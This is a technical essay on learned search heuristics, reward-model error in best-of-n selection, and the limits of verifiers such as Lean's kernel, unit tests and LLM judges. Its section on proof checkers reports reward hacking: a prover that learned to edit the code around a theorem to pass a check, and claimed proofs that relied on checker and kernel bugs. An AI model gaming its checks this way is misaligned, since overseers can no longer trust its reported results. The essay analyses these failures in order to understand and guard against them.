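The new loss cut overestimates by a factor of 700 on the 7-edge database and by nearly 7,000 on the 8-corner one. It also lowered the average estimate on the 7-edge database from 8.44 to 7.45, so the heuristic guides search less well, though still better than a compressed table of similar size. Shrinking the 8-corner network to 0.24 MB raised its overestimation rate to 1 × 10⁻³.

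Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the 8-corner network as fully admissible, but the overestimation rate in their table corresponds to about 26 of the 88 million entries. On the 7-edge database, it corresponds to about 10,000. Even one such entry breaks admissibility for the full cube. Applying a shortest solution for that corner pattern in reverse to a solved cube produces a real arrangement whose true distance equals the database entry, so the network overestimates that distance.

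### Subtracting a safety margin

Another approach is to measure the largest overestimate on a set of validation states and subtract it from every estimate. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* combines this with an asymmetric loss (α = 100) and training targets that are deliberately too low. The method calculates each target much as DeepCubeA does, then subtracts 0.1. These deductions add up along a path, so if training were exact and each move added 1 to the distance, the estimates would settle at about 90% of the true distance.

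On the 8-puzzle, a network trained with squared error was admissible on 66% of test states. In a separate test, the share of admissible estimates was 91.8% with the low targets alone, 98.0% with the asymmetric loss added, and 100% on the validation states with the margin subtracted.

The margin has a flaw, however. True distances are expensive to compute, so the method uses the scramble depth d, the number of random moves that produced the state, and sets

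δ = the largest value of h(s) − d on the validation states, or zero if none is positive.

This may make the margin too small, although the paper describes it as conservative because h* is at most d. That inequality means h − d can be smaller than the true overestimate, h − h*. For example, if two pairs of turns in a 10-turn scramble cancel out, six turns are enough to solve it. An estimate of 9 is at least 3 too high, yet h − d is −1 and adds nothing to the margin. Subtracting δ ensures that the estimate is at most d on the validation states, which is weaker than admissibility. The 100% admissibility reported for the 2×2 Rubik's Cube is also relative to scramble depth.

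A small version of the puzzle Lights Out has only 512 states, so every state was checked. The network trained with squared error overestimated 13.48% of them, and the networks trained with the asymmetric loss overestimated none. But the paper also reports that the squared-error network had no overestimates on a test set of 10,000 random scrambles. The two results for the squared-error network are hard to reconcile, because 10,000 random scrambles should reach nearly all of the 512 states.

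### Checking every state

Li and colleagues obtained networks that never overestimate the distances in the database they were trained on. Their first method also uses a network that outputs a probability for each distance. It adds up the probabilities, starting from distance zero, and returns the first distance at which the total reaches a threshold q, rather than the most probable distance. Lowering q lowers the estimates. They checked every state in the database and chose the largest q that produced no overestimates.

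This q can be extremely small. In one example, the network gave a probability of 0.99 to a value of 2 for a state whose correct value was 1, and only 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ to the correct value. Setting q to the smaller probability corrects the estimate for that state and lowers the estimate for another from 9 to 7. With margins this small, the search must run the network with exactly the same arithmetic as the check did.

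Their second method trains another network on the states that the first one overestimates and returns the lower of the two estimates. Taking the minimum can't create a new overestimate, so the process ends if each added network fixes at least one state. Two networks were enough for a database of about 500 million states. An older method from 2008 stored the remaining exceptions in a table. For Futuhi and Sturtevant's 8-corner network, that table would need only about 26 entries.

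On the 15-puzzle, search with a pair of these two-network heuristics needed about 110,000 expansions per problem, compared with 857,000 for compressed tables of similar size. But each network estimate took longer to compute, so the total time was about three seconds for both, compared with 0.03 seconds for the uncompressed tables.

All these constructions depend on the correct value for every state in the database. The designers could compute those values because they replaced the full puzzle with an abstract one small enough to solve completely. Distances in the abstract puzzle are lower bounds on distances in the original.

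Nobody can do the same for answers in language. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, too many for a program to check. Finding the correct value of even one answer may require human judgement. The Rubik's Cube is also too large to enumerate, but it can be abstracted into smaller problems whose exact solutions give a lower bound on the number of moves needed. Nobody knows of a smaller problem whose exact solution bounds the quality of every possible summary or piece of advice.

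### What a sample can guarantee

If a heuristic can't be checked on every state, it can be tested on a sample. If it doesn't overestimate on any of 10,000 independently drawn states, one can be 95% confident that its overestimation rate on states drawn in the same way is below about 3 in 10,000. The test sample must be separate from the one used to set a safety margin, because the margin was chosen to remove overestimates in that sample.

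Sakaue and Oki studied how well A* performs on new problems after a designer tunes its heuristic to perform well on N practice problems. If the heuristic is flexible enough to produce any pattern of results on N problems, good practice results are weak evidence that A* will do well on new ones.

Pseudo-dimension measures this flexibility. Take N problems and set a threshold for each, such as a path length of 2.5. There are 2^N ways to divide the problems into those with results above and below their thresholds. A family of heuristics shatters the problems if, for every division, some heuristic in the family produces it. The pseudo-dimension P is the largest number of problems that the family can shatter.

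A standard theorem then implies that, with high probability, the average result on N random practice problems differs from the expected result on new problems by at most about H·√(P/N), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where H is the largest possible result. This bound holds for every heuristic in the family at once, including one the designer tuned on those same problems.

Greedy best-first search depends only on how the heuristic ranks the n states, and there are n! rankings. Shattering N problems requires at least 2^N different patterns of results, so 2^N can't exceed n!, and P is at most about n log n. A* is more complicated because it adds g to the heuristic value, and g changes as the search finds new paths. Sakaue and Oki's general bound for A* is of order n² log n, but it drops to n log n if edge costs are integers of moderate size.

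Sakaue and Oki also proved a lower bound on P by constructing n − 4 problems on n states such that, for any subset of the problems, some heuristic makes greedy search or A* return a path that is too long on exactly that subset. P is therefore at least of order n when the designer can set each state's estimate freely, so the n log n bounds are within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. For A* with arbitrary edge costs, a wide gap remains between n and n² log n, and they call closing it a major open problem.

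For the quality of solutions, they replaced the loss itself with an upper bound, the summed inconsistency along an optimal path. This brings the n² log n down to n log n even without the restriction on edge costs. Futuhi and Sturtevant did the same with their theorem about the largest overestimate on an optimal path, which gives

expected loss ≤ average largest overestimate on the practice problems + about Ĥ·√(n/N),

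where Ĥ is the largest value that this overestimate can take.

The second term is very large in practice. For a graph the size of the 8-corner database, n is 88 million, and reducing the term to a tenth of Ĥ takes about 100n, or 8.8 billion, practice problems. Futuhi and Sturtevant assume a fixed graph and a fixed goal, so problems differ only in their start state, and there are only n of them. The designer could check all of them using far fewer practice problems than the bound needs to be useful.

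For neural networks, they replace n with a quantity that grows roughly with the number of layers times the number of weights. This helps greatly on the full cube, where n is far larger. But their 8-corner network has about a million weights, so the theorem would still require many millions of practice problems, each with a known optimal solution.

The guarantee also applies only to the average loss. If the expected loss is at most 0.1 moves, then at most 10% of new problems can have a loss of one move or more, but we can't tell from the bound which problems these are, and the loss on rare problems may be much larger.

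Probably approximately correct search, introduced by Roni Stern, Ariel Felner and Robert Holte in 2011, lets the user choose ε and δ, and stops when its solution costs at most 1 + ε times the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. One way to decide when to stop is to sample solved problems and record the ratio of true cost to estimated cost. Suppose this ratio is at least 1.1 in 95% of the samples, and the estimate for a new start state is 50. Then the optimum is at least 55 with probability 95%, and a solution costing 60 is within about 9% of the optimum with the same probability. The 55 serves as a lower bound on the optimum, like f_min in focal search, but unlike f_min it may be wrong.

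### New problems and the states a search visits

All these sampling guarantees assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. When they don't, solutions can get worse, as DeepCubeA's did on the 15-puzzle. It found a shortest solution for 99.4% of 500 randomly scrambled puzzles, but for only 17.6% of the 17 positions furthest from the goal, where its solutions were 2.8 moves too long on average. Yet all its solutions were optimal on the three Rubik's Cube positions that Agostinelli and colleagues tested as the furthest from the goal. The theory doesn't predict which of these will happen, because it covers only problems from the sampled distribution.

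Even when the problems come from the right distribution, an overestimation rate describes states drawn at random, while the suboptimality of A* depends on the states along an optimal path, which are not a random sample. About half the entries in the 8-corner database are at distance 9, and only 18 are at distance 1, but every solution of a scrambled cube passes through one of those 18 patterns just before its last turn. A network that overestimated only these 18 entries would have an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, lower than the 3 × 10⁻⁷ that Futuhi and Sturtevant achieved. Yet every optimal path would contain an overestimate, so A* would no longer be guaranteed to find an optimal solution for any scrambled cube.

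The search also favours states with low estimates, so it encounters optimistic errors more often than random sampling would. In A*, these errors only slow the search, but a test on random states can badly underestimate the slowdown.

Sakaue and Oki's approach avoids this second difficulty because it scores complete searches. Each practice result comes from running A* on a problem, so it already reflects the states the search visited. But the result applies only to the search procedure tested. If the designer changes the weight or the stopping rule, the search may visit different states, so the designer has to measure the practice results again.

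## When the learned score also chooses the answer

A* measures the cost of the path it returns, whereas best-of-n relies on the learned score of the answer it picks. This reliance creates a second source of loss, which admissibility does not limit.

### Two errors instead of one

Among the candidate answers, let y* be the one with the highest true reward and ŷ the one with the highest learned score. The loss from trusting the score is r*(y*) − r*(ŷ). Adding and subtracting the two learned scores gives

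r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) = [r*(y*) − r̂(y*)] + [r̂(y*) − r̂(ŷ)] + [r̂(ŷ) − r*(ŷ)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because no candidate scores higher than ŷ. Dropping it leaves

r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) ≤ [r*(y*) − r̂(y*)] + [r̂(ŷ) − r*(ŷ)].

The loss is therefore at most the pessimistic error on the best answer plus the optimistic error on the chosen answer.

An admissible score never falls below the true reward, so the pessimistic error on the best answer is zero or less, but the optimistic error on the chosen answer can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose a good answer has a true reward of 0.9 and a learned score of 0.9, while a bad answer has a true reward of 0.2 and a learned score of 1.0. This score is admissible, and it is exactly right about the best answer. It still picks the bad one and loses 0.7. (The bound is 0 + 0.8. The spare 0.1 is the lead that the bad answer has in learned score.)

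The bound on A*'s suboptimality depends only on pessimistic error, measured as the heuristic's largest overestimate on an optimal path. When the learned score also chooses the answer, an optimistic error on any candidate matters if it is large enough to rank that candidate first.

Admissibility is also too easy to achieve here, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a designer can make the model admissible by adding a large enough constant to every score, without changing which answer scores highest. This lowers the pessimistic error by the constant and raises the optimistic error by the same amount. The trick doesn't work on a road map because the heuristic has to be zero at the destination.

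The useful one-sided condition is that the score never exceeds the true reward, which is the reverse of admissibility. Under this condition, the loss is at most the amount by which the score underestimates the best answer's reward. Methods that lower the scores of doubtful answers are attempts to approximate this condition.

If every score is within ε of the true value, each of the two errors is at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε. No smaller bound holds in general. With ε = 0.1, answers worth 0.9 and 0.7 can both score 0.8, and the loss is 0.2 if the worse one is chosen.

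Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same bound for a program that predicts the success of different ways to use computing time and picks the one with the highest prediction. He also gives a sharper bound. The loss is at most the difference between the largest and smallest signed errors among the options, so an error that all options share cancels out. If the best option beats the runner-up by more than this difference, the program always picks it.

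### Why a small average error is not enough

Training reduces the average error, but the 2ε bound requires a limit on every error. Suppose the base model writes the bad answer from the example once in 10,000 draws, and the learned score is exact for every other answer. The root-mean-square error is √(0.8² / 10,000) = 0.008. If no error were larger than that, the loss would be at most 0.016. But a search that considers every possible answer returns the bad one and loses 0.7. A test on 1,000 random answers would miss the bad answer about 90% of the time.

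A cleverer selection rule can't fully repair this. Huang and colleagues proved that for any rule there is some true reward, and some reward model with root-mean-square error ε on the base model's answers, for which the loss is at least

¼ · √C · ε.

Here C measures coverage. When the benchmark is to always give one particular good answer, C is one divided by the probability that the base model writes that answer. If the model writes it once in 10,000 draws, √C is 100, and an average error of 0.008 is compatible with an unavoidable loss of 0.2. The average error is a poor guide to the error on answers that the base model seldom writes, and a strong search is valuable because it finds such answers.

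### Exact search on translation models

If a learned objective is good enough, better search should give better answers. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this on neural translation models in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* by eliminating search errors.

A translation model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the source sentence and the words written so far. A translation's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its words and of the marker that ends the sentence. The usual way to look for a high-scoring translation is beam search, which repeatedly extends partial translations by one word and keeps only the n best. It may drop the beginning of the highest-scoring translation.

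Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation. It uses the score of the beam-search translation as an initial lower bound, explores partial translations depth first, and abandons any whose score falls below the bound. This is safe because the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so adding words only lowers a translation's score. Whenever the search completes a better translation, it raises the bound to that translation's score. In heuristic search terms, the cost is the negative log-probability and the heuristic is zero, which is admissible.

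They ran three kinds of search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, and the length ratio is the output's length divided by the human translation's length.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Missed the highest score | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (best next word) | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
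| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The classical guarantee held in Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, where exact search found the translation that the model scored highest for every sentence. For more than half of the sentences, that translation was the empty string. Beam search had produced decent translations only because it failed to find the highest-scoring ones. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

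A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of the sentences. At that width, BLEU was already falling because the translations were getting too short. Three other models, one of them a highly tuned competition entry, gave the highest score to the empty translation for between 26% and 48% of the sentences. The main model nearly always scored the empty translation highest for sentences of more than 40 tokens.

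Each added word lowers a translation's probability. Forty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.00013, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 scores higher.

Forbidding very short output didn't fix this. With a minimum of a quarter of the source length, exact search often chose translations between 0.3 and 0.5 times the source length. Dividing each score by the translation's length worked better, raising exact search from 27.2 BLEU to 36.4 on the 48% of sentences used for this comparison, though plain beam search had 37.0. When Stahlberg and Byrne gave exact search the length of the human translation, it reached 37.9 and beat beam search. So the model seems to rank translations of equal length fairly well, and most of the damage comes from comparing different lengths. This fits the point about shared errors, because a bias that depends only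 on length cancels between translations of equal length.

Stahlberg's later survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), reports the same pattern for another English–German model, with BLEU highest at a beam of 10 and output too short at larger beams. These models are long out of date, and a modern reward model may not favor empty output. The exact-search experiment is still useful because the terrible translations it returned were the true maxima of the learned objective, so search errors can't explain them.

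### Proof search with an exact final test

Using an exact test at the final step, instead of the learned score, removes the overestimation error on the chosen answer. The clearest example is proof search in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, where a small core program called the kernel checks the proofs.

In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for this task. Each state in its search consists of the goals left to prove and the facts available for proving them. An edge is a tactic, a short command such as one that splits a goal into cases. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more tactics the longest remaining branch of the proof will need. That estimate, a learned h that nobody has shown to be admissible, guides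 a tree search. However, AlphaProof counts a theorem as proved only when the kernel accepts the complete proof.

Under this arrangement, longer searches found more proofs. On a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of processing on one chip and 43.7% with twelve hours. On university-level competition problems, the share rose from 27.9% to 39.4%. Continuing a search can't make the result worse, because it can only add a proof where there was none.

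The exact test also works on guessed answers. Some problems at the 2024 IMO asked solvers to find something, such as all functions with a certain property, so a language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days on each.

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) relies on an even less dependable guide, a proof that the system writes in ordinary language, breaks into lemmas and translates into Lean. Mistakes are common in both the argument and the translation. In one draft for the 2025 IMO, the system confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that keeps decreasing, but it corrected the mistake while turning the draft into a formal proof. It solved five of that year's six problems, each with a machine-checked proof.

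### What a proof checker leaves exposed

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but checking the proof cannot show whether the statement means what its author intended.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. Many are duplicates, since the variants overlap, and some are false alarms. But 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate of an error, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. In one case the hypotheses contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed and the proof was trivial.

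Arithmetic is a common source of errors in formal statements. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0, and division by zero also gives 0. A statement that looks right on paper can become false, or much easier to prove, when a subtraction gives 0 instead of a negative number. If this makes an easy proof possible, a prover that looks for any valid proof will use it.

AlphaProof and Aristotle avoided the problem at the IMO because people wrote the formal statements. For AlphaProof's training, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did little harm there, since AlphaProof could still practise on a formal statement that didn't match the original problem. Relying on AI to check the statements is riskier. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three wrong statements survived several rounds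 of review by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples.

The software around the kernel is another weak point. In older versions of Lean, the tactic "apply?" could report success even though the kernel had never checked a finished proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three claimed proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) shows one such proof, which has a base case, an inductive step and a conclusion, but the inductive step tries several tactics that fail and then falls back on "apply?". The file compiled, but an audit of the axioms behind it flagged the proof.

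The largest reported case comes from training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, rewarded a model for proofs that compiled and left the target theorem unchanged. Around the 80th training step, the success rate shot up. The checking program had allowed the model to edit the definitions and commands surrounding the theorem, and the model had learned to cheat that way. They wrote a stricter check, resumed training from step 80, and compared the two models on 1,024 problems:

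| Check | Model trained on the old check | Model trained on the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, with the theorem unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The old check ranked the worse model above the better one. Training changes the model's weights and search only draws more candidates, but both favour whatever the checker accepts.

Even the kernel has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a reduced version of the bug. The bug also got past comparator, the tool for checking proofs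 from untrusted sources, according to the release notes for Lean (2026). A Lean (2026) release six days earlier had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A later version of Lean closed three more routes to a false proof, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. These three need deliberately constructed input, so an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger them, but a strong search rewarded for getting proofs accepted might.

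Still, these failures differ from a reward model's errors in how they can be fixed. Once someone finds a bug in a proof checker, developers can correct the faulty code and recheck every old proof with the new version. A reward model that overrates some answers has no line of code to correct, and retraining it may shift the errors to other answers.

### Checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers

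Unit tests are weaker than a proof checker, and so is a language model acting as a judge. Suppose a system draws answers one at a time and returns the first that such a checker accepts. Let p be the chance that a drawn answer is correct, s the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A draw yields a correct acceptance with probability ps and a false one with probability (1 − p)f. The precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore

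precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Precision doesn't depend on the number of tries. Each draw is independent of the earlier rejections, so an answer that passes on the hundredth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. If f is zero, precision is 100% for any s above zero, so a proof checker can reject some good proofs without lowering its precision.

With any other f, the difficulty of the problem matters a great deal. Take a checker that accepts every correct answer and only 2% of wrong ones. If 5% of draws are correct, precision is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.019), or 72%. If one draw in a thousand is correct, it is 5%. (Screening for a rare disease has the same problem: most positive results are false even when the test is good.)

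More tries do make it likelier that the system returns something. Iyengar writes the chance of a correct result within N tries as precision × (1 − (1 − q)^N), where q = ps + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts a draw. For the harder problem, this gives:

| Tries allowed | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 100 | 4% | 84% | 12% |
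| 1,000 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

To reach 95% precision on this problem, the checker could accept at most about one in 19,000 wrong answers. A checker that is accurate enough for easy problems can therefore be useless for hard ones, which are the reason for searching.

If the checker is a learned score with a pass mark, raising the mark lowers f and usually lowers s too. Going from s = 1 and f = 0.02 to s = 0.5 and f = 0.001 would raise precision on the hard problem from 5% to 33%, but the system would need about 14 times as many draws to accept an answer. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that the available combinations of s and f, together with coverage, determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best.

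### Resampling programs until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests in both are limited, but other researchers had written much larger test suites for them. They used the original tests as the checker and the larger suites to decide whether a program was actually correct. For most models, they had 200 programs per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

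Programs that passed the thin tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. The formula predicts this, since a weaker model has a lower p. For several models, precision was below the single-try accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so no number of samples would let them match it.

The incorrect programs that passed the thin tests had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers, and the thin tests contained only whole numbers. Others crashed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. The thorough tests also had faults. For 28 tasks, every program that passed the thin tests failed the thorough ones, mainly because the function that compared outputs failed on very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues excluded those tasks.

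They also asked how many tries are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program, deducted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models shown, even when the score ignored the computation used. With a penalty of c, returning an accepted program raises the expected score only if precision exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. A weak model may fall below that even on its first try, in which case it scores better on average by not trying at all.

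The number of tries matters because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones, even though precision is constant for any single task. Programs for easy tasks usually pass early, so a program that passes late probably belongs to a hard task, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per try, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. A program that passes on the first try is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second try and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, a second try is worth making but a third isn't.

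The value of f can also vary with the model. Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models pass the tests more often, both on these two benchmarks and on a harder set of contest problems. The accepted programs from these models can still be right more often overall, because p is also higher. But a value of f measured on one model's mistakes may be too low for a more capable one.

### Asking more judges

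On many tasks, the correct answer is among the samples, and the hard part is picking it out. In Iyengar's data on MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems with enough samples, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

Consulting several judges would work if their mistakes were independent, but they often aren't. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of the same problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote reinforces the verdict most judges share, even when it is wrong.

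Suppose half of all answers are correct, and each judge accepts any correct answer with probability 0.9. Of the wrong answers, 40% are plausible, and each judge accepts these with probability 0.7. Every judge rejects the rest. A single judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 28% of wrong ones, for a precision of 76%. A very large panel accepts every correct answer and all the plausible wrong ones, for a precision of 71%.

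Iyengar proved that, in general, extra votes lower the maximum precision that unlimited sampling can reach if and only if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. In the example, they multiply false acceptances by 1.43 and correct ones by 1.11. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500, so a larger panel lowered the maximum precision there, but they didn't meet it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

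## Bounds on the errors of best-of-n selection

A large sample is likely to contain some rare answers that the reward model overrates, but best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. This limit makes it possible to bound its errors using only the reward model's average error, though the bounds weaken as n grows.

### How far n draws can shift the base model

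Best-of-n draws its n answers independently and returns the one with the highest learned score, so the probability of each result can be calculated exactly. Let π(y) be the probability that the base model writes the answer y, and F(y) the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n. Subtracting the cases in which they all score strictly lower gives the probability that best-of-n returns y. If no two answers share a score, this is

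π_n(y) = F(y)^n − (F(y) − π(y))^n,

a formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use to analyse the method. Between 0 and 1 the slope of x^n is never more than n, so π_n(y) ≤ n·π(y).

The same reasoning covers a class of bad answers. If the base model produces one with probability p, n draws contain none with probability (1 − p)^n. Best-of-n therefore returns one with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, and with exactly that probability if the bad answers always score highest. For p = 10⁻⁴, this bound is about 1% at n = 100, 10% at n = 1,000 and 63% at n = 10,000.

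Meanwhile, each extra draw helps less as n grows. On average, the selected answer has a higher learned score than a fraction n/(n + 1) of the base model's answers, which is 90% at n = 9 and 99% at n = 99. Going from 9 draws to 99 raises that fraction by nine percentage points, but makes the fault with p = 10⁻⁴ about eleven times as likely to appear.

### From average error to expected error

Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on y, and let ε² be its mean squared error on answers from the base model. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so for the answer that best-of-n returns,

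(average e)² ≤ Σ π_n(y)·e(y)² ≤ n · Σ π(y)·e(y)² = n·ε².

The expected error on the returned answer is therefore at most √(n·ε²), or ε√n. With ε = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100. At n = 400 it reaches 1, the largest error possible, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The bound can be nearly tight. Suppose 99% of answers have a true reward and a learned score of 0.9, while the other 1% have a true reward of 0.45 and a learned score of 0.95. Then ε is √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05. Best-of-100 returns one of the overrated answers 63% of the time, for an average error of 0.32 against a bound of 0.5. At n = 4 the average error is 0.02 against a bound of 0.1, and for very large n it levels off at 0.5 while the bound keeps growing. If p is the fraction of answers that the verifier overrates, the bound is close to the average error around n = 1/p, where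 samples begin to include an overrated answer regularly. The bound has to keep growing because it covers every possible fault in the verifier, and for any n, the verifier could overrate a fraction 1/n of answers.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so we can stretch or shift them in any way that preserves their order, measure ε after each change, and keep the smallest value. The arbitrary zero point of reward models trained on comparisons therefore doesn't make ε arbitrary.

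### Coverage and the best number of samples

The bound on expected error is lowest at n = 1, but a single draw may be poor, so a useful guarantee must also account for the chance that the sample contains a good answer. Huang and colleagues do this by comparing best-of-n with a benchmark, which can be any way of answering the prompt. The regret is the benchmark's expected true reward minus that of best-of-n.

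For a general benchmark, the coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from the benchmark, where π*(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the benchmark and the base model give y. Suppose the base model is right 5% of the time and the benchmark is the base model restricted to right answers. Each right answer is then 20 times as likely under the benchmark as under the base model, so C = 20.

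For rewards between 0 and 1, and up to a constant factor, they proved that

regret ≤ C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²),

provided that n is at least a constant times C·log(1/ε). The second term is the bound on expected error. The first falls as n grows, because a larger sample can imitate more of what the benchmark does. Best-of-n can't imitate it on answers that the benchmark gives far more than n times as often as the base model. Since C is the average ratio, the ratio exceeds a value M for at most a share C/M of the benchmark's answers. Setting M to n/log(1/ε) gives the first term.

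Balancing the two terms gives the best sample size and the regret at that size:

n ≈ (C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), regret ≈ (C·ε²·log(1/ε))^(1/3).

A stronger guarantee holds if the ratio π*(y)/π(y) is bounded for every answer, not just on average. Let C∞ be its largest value. The first term then becomes exp(−n/C∞), which falls much faster as n grows, so a smaller sample is enough. With n ≈ C∞·log(1/ε), the regret is about √(C∞·ε²·log(1/ε)).

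In the example with 5% right answers, both coefficients are 20. For ε = 0.005, and with the unknown constants set to 1, the general theorem gives a recommended number of draws of about 770 and a regret bound of 0.28. The stronger theorem gives about 106 draws and a bound of 0.06. These figures are only a rough guide because the actual constants are unknown, but they show how much the form of coverage matters.

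The coefficients can also differ greatly. Suppose the benchmark gives one answer 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, while the base model produces the first answer half the time and the second once in a million draws. Then C is about 3 and C∞ is 1,000. Huang and colleagues expect such gaps to be common, though not on tasks where each answer is either right or wrong.

They also proved that the worst-case regret of best-of-n does grow with n. For any n above a small constant and any ε up to ¼, there is a problem with modest coverage on which the regret is at least of order √(n·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The problem can depend on n, as the fault did in the earlier example.

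Tuning n can't fully solve this, because for every n there is a problem with bounded coverage on which the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3). The earlier limit for any selection rule, ¼·√C·ε, is proportional to ε when C is fixed. A reward model that is ten times as accurate therefore lowers this limit tenfold, but lowers the best general guarantee for best-of-n only about 4.6-fold. Inference-time pessimism, a selection rule by Huang and colleagues, reaches the limit up to a constant factor.

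In practice nobody knows C or ε for a new prompt, so we can't use the formula to calculate the best n, although it shows why one exists.

### Divergence from the base model

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection has moved from the base model. This is the average of log(π_n(y)/π(y)) over the answers that best-of-n returns. They can then plot best-of-n on the same axis as models trained by reinforcement learning, which usually penalizes the same quantity.

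Because the ratio is at most n, the divergence is at most log n. A sharper value comes from ranking answers by the share u of base-model answers that score lower. If duplicates are negligible, the ratio at rank u is n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model gives 0.64 at n = 4, 3.6 at n = 100 and 8.2 at n = 10,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if the base model writes only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n almost always returns the higher-scoring one as n grows, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate when duplicates are rare. If no answer has a probability above δ,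 the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.02 for n = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

A small KL divergence doesn't by itself keep errors small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for heavy-tailed scores, whose chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. For any such distribution, there is another whose average score is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as we like.

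For example, suppose the base model's answers score above t with probability t⁻³. A trained model that raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average score, at a divergence from the base model of about 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 10⁻⁵ instead adds as much, at a divergence of about 0.0003, and in either case the added score may be entirely error.

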